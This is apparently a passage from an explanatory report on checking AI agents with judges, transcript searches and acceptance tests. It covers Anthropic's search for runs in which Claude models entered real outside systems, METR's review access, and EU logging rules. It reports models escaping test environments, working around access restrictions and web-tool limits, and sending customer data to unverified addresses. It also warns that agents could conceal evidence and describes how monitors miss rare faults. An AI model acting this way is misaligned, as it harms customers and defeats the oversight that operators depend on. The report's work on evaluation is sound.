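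Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common the fault is in the test set. Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 look for faulty airline tasks in a set where half were faulty. It caught 92% of the faulty tasks (its recall), and its precision was 66%. It also flagged nearly half of the sound tasks. At those rates, if only one task in 1,000 had been faulty, about one flag in 500 would have been correct. A buyer can't interpret a judge's 66% precision without knowing what share of the test cases were faulty.

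If the judge checks each action separately, longer runs are more likely to cause false alarms. With a 1% false alarm rate per action, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one flag. This may help explain why Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, even though flagging 1% of that run's 1,881 actions would produce about 19 flags. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would produce about as many in a harmless run of that length.

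Adding a second judge can remove many false alarms. If a second judge with the same error rates reads the 1,094 flagged runs and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it will flag about 90 harmful runs and ten harmless ones. Precision rises from 9% to 90%, but the second judge misses five harmful runs that the first one caught. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because two models can misread the same transcript in the same way.

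Human reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged flawed training environments, but reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. At 9% precision, there is about a 40% chance that ten flags in a row are all false, and a reviewer who has just dismissed ten may not look hard at the eleventh. An operator can test for this by putting a few known bad runs in the queue.

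### Measuring what the judge misses

People who read the flagged runs can find the false alarms but not the misses, which are among the unflagged runs, so Dubois and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of those too. That works for common faults, but the example above has only five harmful runs among 98,906, so reading 300 of them gives about a 1.5% chance of finding one.

To test a judge on rare faults, the evaluator can insert a known fault into copies of good runs and measure recall, the share of faulty copies the judge flags. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) did this with a simulated support desk and found that recall on such a test can be badly misleading. A small open model that was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of four kinds of fault. But none of those faults changed the reply, so the judge received the same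 input for the faulty run as for the clean one, and its apparent recall was just the rate at which it flagged clean runs.

Mohammadi subtracts the flag rate on the original clean runs from the flag rate on the faulty copies. This difference, called paired discrimination, was zero for the judge that had only the request and reply. When the same model had to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four kinds and none of 100 clean runs.

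The second judge is clearly much better, but 100 clean runs are too few to show that it would work in a search for rare faults. Its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. (The rule of three gives 3% because it sets only an upper limit, while Mohammadi's interval is two-sided.) If one run in 1,000 is harmful and the judge catches every harmful run, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct at a 3.6% false alarm rate, and all of them would be correct if it raised no false alarms. To narrow that range, an evaluator needs thousands of clean runs, which are usually easy to collect because most real runs are harmless.

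Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, because a real agent that skips a check may write several messages explaining why the check wasn't needed.

### Judges on long transcripts

Accuracy on short transcripts is a poor guide to accuracy on long ones. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can label the steps in an agent's run as good or bad and find the first error. On the longest quarter of the runs, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points for finding the first error and by 4 to 13 points for labeling individual steps. A version of Gemini that reasoned before answering lost relatively little accuracy, unlike the version without reasoning.

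The benchmark also describes judges making opposite kinds of mistakes. They missed small factual errors and policy violations buried in long text, but they also marked correct steps as wrong after over-interpreting a rule or applying one that didn't exist. Telling a judge to be stricter might reduce the first kind of mistake but make the second more common.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied the length of artificial agent sessions from 2 to 64 turns. Two of the seven models it tested were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. Overall accuracy under the most favourable conditions fell only from 90.0% on single-turn sessions to 86.3% at 16 turns, which made the problem look small. When the transcript held no information that could separate the two kinds of session, accuracy stayed at about 50%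 at every length, and a better judge would not have helped.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies an agent in real use that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. It compares the system's built-in judge with people who read every transcript in a test set. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed, and it did worse the more a problem depended on connecting different turns.

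Length may not be the only cause. The judge's rubric covered the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so some of the problems may have been outside its scope. An operator with such a judge should probably fix the rubric before paying for a better model.

These studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't give a general accuracy figure for long transcripts. Dubois and colleagues list the effect of length as an open question. For now, an operator has to test the judge on runs as long as the agent's longest.

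One common remedy is to split a long transcript into sections and judge each separately. This works for faults that are visible in one place, such as an insult or a deleted file. In the refund run, however, a judge that sees only the section containing the refund can't tell whether the agent opened the customer's profile earlier. For a rule like that, a program can list every lookup and change in the whole run, in order, so that the judge reads a short list instead of the full transcript. If the rule is precise enough, the program can apply it without a judge, as Rabinovich and colleagues did when they counted near misses.

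### Anthropic's search for seven runs

One of the largest transcript searches any company has described uncovered the seven runs in which Claude models entered real outside systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic started checking its own hacking evaluations two days later.

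Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By the day after the review began, the company had identified three incidents involving six runs.

That is about one harmful run in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six, and Anthropic would have needed to sample about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Even then, the sample might have included only one of the three incidents, because four of the six runs attacked the same company. The other two incidents each happened in a single run, so a sample of 1,000 would have had a 0.7% chance of including either one in particular.

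Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The earliest of the six runs took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic used an agentic search, in which an AI agent searches the transcripts, because there were so many of them and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR's investigation. They contained the seventh harmful run, which dated from January, three months before the earliest incidents listed in the July report.

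No calculation based on the 141,006 runs could have revealed this gap. Sampling formulas apply only to the collection searched, and even a perfect judge can't flag a transcript it never receives. An operator can look for such gaps by comparing the number of transcripts in the collection with a separate count of runs, such as one from billing records or the job scheduler.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, which Claude reviewed in a second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

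Two stages make sense at this scale because searching each transcript for web addresses takes very little compute and removes 98% of the reading. The drawback is that the second stage never receives a harmful run that the first stage overlooks. For example, an agent that deleted a company's files without going online might leave no web address for the first stage to find. Anthropic was looking for unauthorised internet access, so the filter suited its purpose, but the result doesn't rule out other kinds of harm.

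A second-stage judge with 99% specificity would still wrongly flag about 92,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts. A search this large therefore needs a judge with much higher specificity, or further stages before people start reading.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful but weak check on recall. Even if they were a random selection of all such incidents, catching four out of four would be consistent with a recall as low as 47%. They weren't random, since Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. The wide search is good evidence that incidents like these were very rare in Anthropic's records, but weaker evidence that there were exactly four.

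The result also covered only cases at least as serious as the known ones. A month later, Anthropic reported milder cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past its web tool's limits. The same report covered the false murder tip in Philadelphia, which Anthropic found in its logs nearly three weeks after it published the results of the wide search. When a company announces that it found nothing else, a buyer should ask how serious a case had to be to count.

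### Whether judges only move the problem

Kirgis and colleagues consider an objection to this approach. Accuracy figures are unreliable partly because graders make mistakes, and an LLM judge with a complicated rubric makes them too. Someone then has to evaluate the judge, and then evaluate that evaluation. It is also expensive to have the best models read million-token transcripts several times while the rubric is still changing. A tester with a fixed budget might learn more by running more tasks.

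They reply that an imperfect judge can still give valuable information at a reasonable cost. In their view, checking a fixed text for one behaviour is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. They also argue that judging takes little compute compared with running the agent, because the judge reads the full text only a few times, while the agent must process its history at every step.

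In a test, a judge model can read the whole transcript for a small fraction of what the run costs. Suppose a run has 500 steps and its transcript grows steadily to a million tokens. The agent's model processes an average of half a million tokens per step, or 250 million in total, while the judge reads one million. Providers usually give large discounts on text that a model has already processed, but even at a tenth of the price, the run costs as much as 25 readings. Paying people to label transcripts and check flags may well cost more than the judge.

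The claim that judging is easier holds best for narrow questions whose answers someone can point to in the text. Checking whether a refund came before an identity lookup, for example, is much easier than handling the customer's request. But finding the step where a long run went wrong is hard even for people, as Shen and colleagues showed, and the judge on the ordering agent missed most problems despite having the transcripts.

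The regress can also end with people checking the judge's labels against the transcripts. That doesn't make the labels certain. The two teams that checked the airline test by hand disagreed about nine of its 50 tasks. Scale also limits how much people can check. Anthropic's staff read flagged outputs from the graders in its September assessment but could not verify them all, and the company advises more caution about absolute rates from a single grader. But people who dispute a flag can at least read the transcript that comes with it, which a pass mark alone doesn't provide.

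A buyer who wants to know whether an agent's accuracy is 80% or 85% is better off with more runs, since reading transcripts does little to narrow that margin of error. But another thousand scores wouldn't show whether the agent ever pays a refund to someone it hasn't identified, because the run that paid Dana Holt's refund scored 1.

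## What a buyer or auditor should ask for before accepting an agent

A vendor needs a result for every run to calculate an accuracy figure, and it has usually stored the transcripts too. A buyer should ask for both before signing, while the vendor still has a reason to agree. Each item helps prevent a false conclusion that the buyer could draw from a score or dashboard.

| What to ask for | False conclusion it guards against |
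|---|---|
| The result of every run of every task, with at least five runs per task | An agent with 80% accuracy has an 80% chance of handling any given request |
| The exact model version, scaffold, prompts, tools and settings | The agent in the test is the agent on sale |
| The grader, its rubric and its known errors | Every pass was good work and every failure was the agent's fault |
| The definition of each dashboard light and the source of its signal | A green light means that the agent did the job |
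| Complete transcripts of runs that the buyer selects | The runs in the vendor's demonstration are typical |
| Every run with a serious violation, and the number of runs searched | No reported harm means no harm |
| The right to rerun the test | The result would come out the same again and will still hold after an update |

The results should include any test rounds the vendor abandoned. Suppose an agent passes each of 50 tasks 80% of the time. If the vendor runs the whole test five times and reports only the best round, the reported accuracy will average about 87%.

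A buyer needs the agent's exact configuration because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend that operators document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever the change affects. They also hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. A figure such as "85% accurate" does not, on its own, define failure or describe the operating conditions.

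The most useful figure about the grader is how often people overturned its verdicts. This should be counted separately for passes and failures, because wrongly passed runs are the ones that put customers at risk.

The buyer should select transcripts from a complete numbered list of runs, which the vendor supplies before it knows which runs will be selected. The agent should also have no access to the software that records them. An October 2026 post listed in METR's *Updates* warns of AI systems covering up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends treating monitoring tools as critical to security. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the runs where its models entered real systems, but an agent with permission to edit its own logs could conceal what it did.

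A vendor should report how many serious violations occurred and in how many runs. Three in 300 runs is a very different record from three in 300,000, and Pan and colleagues complain that incident reports rarely record how much the system was in use. The vendor should also explain how it searched for violations, because a count of zero may only mean that it didn't look.

### An acceptance test with 250 runs

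Even complete evidence from a vendor mostly covers the vendor's tasks. Suppose an airline instead draws 50 tasks from its own past requests, matching its usual mix of request types, and has the agent attempt each task five times on a test copy of the booking system.

Before the first run, the airline writes down three limits. Average success must be at least 85%. Pass^5, here the share of tasks that pass all five times, must be at least 70%. No run may contain a serious violation, which the airline defines as sending money or personal data to someone the agent has not identified, paying more than the airline owes, or cancelling a booking without permission. Settling the definition in advance avoids an argument over each case and keeps a privacy breach from being scored as "medium" severity.

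The airline also writes down how it will review the runs. A program will list every payment, message and booking change in all 250 runs and flag any that came before a successful identity lookup. People will read every run with a flagged action, every failed run, and one randomly chosen passing run of each task.

| Passes out of five | Tasks | Passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 180 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 |
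| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agent passes 220 of 250 runs, or 88%, and passes 36 of 50 tasks every time, so its pass^5 is 72%. It meets the first two limits. But the program flags four runs in which the agent sent an itinerary to a new email address without identifying the customer, as in Dana Holt's case. Reviewers confirm all four. The grader had passed these runs, two from each of two tasks. The agent fails the third limit, so the airline rejects it.

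Besides the flagged runs, the plan requires people to read 30 failed runs and 48 passing ones, which takes about 13 hours at ten minutes each. That reading alone could have missed all four violations. Each of the two tasks had five passing runs, two of which contained violations, so there was a 36% chance that the random selection would include none of them.

If the 50 tasks represent the airline's work, a rate of four runs in 250 would mean that, at 10,000 requests a day, the agent sends 160 itineraries a day to people it hasn't identified. A buyer can cite this figure to a vendor, who may object that four runs in 250 is a small number.

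If the vendor changes the scaffold to block emails to new addresses until the agent has checked the customer's identity, the airline should repeat the whole test, because the change could affect other tasks. It should rerun the two tasks with violations to check the repair, but draw 50 new tasks to recalculate the limits, since the vendor may have tuned the agent to the old ones.

If none of the 250 new runs has a serious violation, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the 3/n rule, or 120 runs a day. The limit rises to about 6% if the agent handles each task the same way every time.

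An agent with a true violation rate of 0.4% would have a 37% chance of completing 250 independent runs without a violation, and would then commit about 40 a day. The limit can also reject a fairly safe agent, since one with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 22% chance of failing. A single violation is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, but the airline needn't rule the vendor out permanently.

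The other two results are less certain than they look because the airline sampled only 50 tasks. Average success on its real workload could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 95%, and pass^5 from 58% to 83%, so either could fall below its limit. Testing 200 tasks with similar results would halve the margin of error for each.

The test also can't rule out faults in situations it didn't include, such as a week when the booking system keeps failing, or customers who have learned that they get a refund if they keep asking. No acceptance test can show that a disaster is extremely rare, either. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that a system meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error.

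If a company can't accept an act at all, it should make the act impossible instead of relying on the test. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its access as if it were untrusted software. They want separate controls, which the agent can't waive, to enforce the rules. The airline's booking system, for example, could refuse any refund without a matching date of birth, whatever the agent requests.

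### Why the limits depend on human review

The airline chose its limits for an agent that acts alone. If a clerk has to approve each action before it takes effect, a violation harms a customer only when the clerk misses it:

rate of harm = violation rate × share of violations that the reviewer misses

Suppose the airline can tolerate harm in one run in 1,000. An agent that acts alone must keep its violation rate at or below 0.1%. If clerks review the agent's actions and miss 10% of violations, the airline could accept a rate of 1%. If they miss half, the limit is 0.2%, which is almost as strict as the limit without review.

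How much clerks miss depends largely on what their screen shows them. For a refund, it needs to show the identity lookup as well as the amount and the card. The airline can measure the miss rate by planting bad runs in the queue, just as it would to test a dashboard. Review after the action doesn't count in this calculation if the action can't be undone, as with the emailed itinerary.

Reviewing every request is also expensive. At one minute each, 10,000 requests a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 clerks. If only 500 of them involve a payment or a message to a new address, one clerk could approve those in a little over eight hours. The airline could then apply the looser limit to those 500 and the stricter one to everything the agent does without approval.

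In recommendations that accompany the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, Princeton advises organizations to set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent, with stricter thresholds for agents that do more on their own. It also recommends that companies report incidents and repeat their tests at regular intervals, because an agent can get worse without anyone noticing. Tests should vary the wording of requests and inject faults instead of using one fixed set of tasks.

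The recommendations don't specify thresholds. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the companies deploying agents know best which risks matter and what level of failure is acceptable, because these depend on their industry, customers and regulators. They want benchmark designers to ask those companies for their limits. That makes sense, but a company may be tempted to choose limits that its preferred agent already meets, which is a good reason to write them down before the test.

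### Getting access to transcripts

Vendors have real reasons to withhold transcripts. A transcript can contain customers' personal data, reveal the vendor's prompts and tools, and leak test answers, which later models might pick up in training. Kirgis and colleagues think vendors can address these concerns by combining anonymisation with gated access, in which independent evaluators read the transcripts under controlled conditions.

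They also want developers to release logs by default, with restrictions where necessary, whenever they publish a model or a major benchmark. The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to publish logs alongside scores, so there is precedent for a buyer to ask for them.

Redaction can destroy the evidence a reviewer needs. If the vendor blacks out every date of birth, the reviewer can't tell whether the date a customer gave matched the one in the profile. If the vendor instead replaces each date with a code, and uses the same code wherever that date appears, the reviewer can check the match without seeing the date.

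Prompts are harder to redact, because a reviewer needs the agent's instructions to judge whether it broke any. A vendor that won't release its prompts could let the buyer's reviewer read them at its office, under a confidentiality agreement, and leave with only the findings.

An acceptance test avoids much of the difficulty of sharing transcripts. The customers are simulated, so there is little personal data to protect, and the test answers belong to the buyer. Only the vendor's own prompts and tools remain secret. If the vendor still refuses to show any transcripts from the test, the buyer has to rely on the score alone.

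### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's 2026 work with Anthropic shows that an outside investigator can obtain extensive access, though a company may still hold some things back. In its September account of the incidents in which Claude models entered real systems, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate them independently. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks and could be extended.

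Anthropic's staff found the seventh harmful run because they were collecting transcripts for METR, so the prospect of outside scrutiny helped even before the investigation began.

METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents. Its list of updates had no such report in late November, but the list is incomplete and omits a METR assessment from earlier that month.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced a broader arrangement on 15 October, in which a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to redact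 certain sensitive information.

These terms are better than some earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to block the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

The new terms had their first public test in November, on the different subject of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators report that they could share their highest-level conclusions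 freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on the redactions, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgement. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

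An ordinary buyer won't get six people into a vendor's office, but it can include these terms in its contract. The reviewer should be free to publish or report conclusions without the vendor's approval. The reviewer should also mark every redaction and state whether a conclusion depends on it. Ideally, the reviewer also sees the full text and judges whether the redactions are reasonable. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

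Anthropic says that evaluators need relevant expertise and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, also stresses expertise and repeatable tests.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that handles airline refunds would normally fall outside this category, so its buyer can't assume the Act requires it to keep logs.

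Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer (the organization that uses the system) monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

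The Act originally set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A buyer should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website, rather than from a vendor's compliance brochure.

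For most high-risk systems, these articles don't list what a log must contain. Remote biometric identification is an exception, with a minimum list that includes the time of each use and the database searched. For other systems, a provider might argue that times, tool names and error codes are enough. A regulator could reply that such a log is useless for identifying risks because it omits the agent's instructions, its messages and the results of its tool calls. Without those, nobody could establish that an agent had claimed to verify a customer it never looked up. The three articles also don't give a buyer the right to read logs the provider holds.

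Six months can also be too short. Anthropic's seventh harmful run was discovered about seven months after it happened. That run was an internal test and did not involve a high-risk system under the Act, but a company that deleted its records after six months would no longer have had the transcript. A buyer's contract should therefore list the parts of the transcript that the vendor must keep, including the instructions and every tool result, and require the vendor to keep them for as long as a customer could bring a claim.
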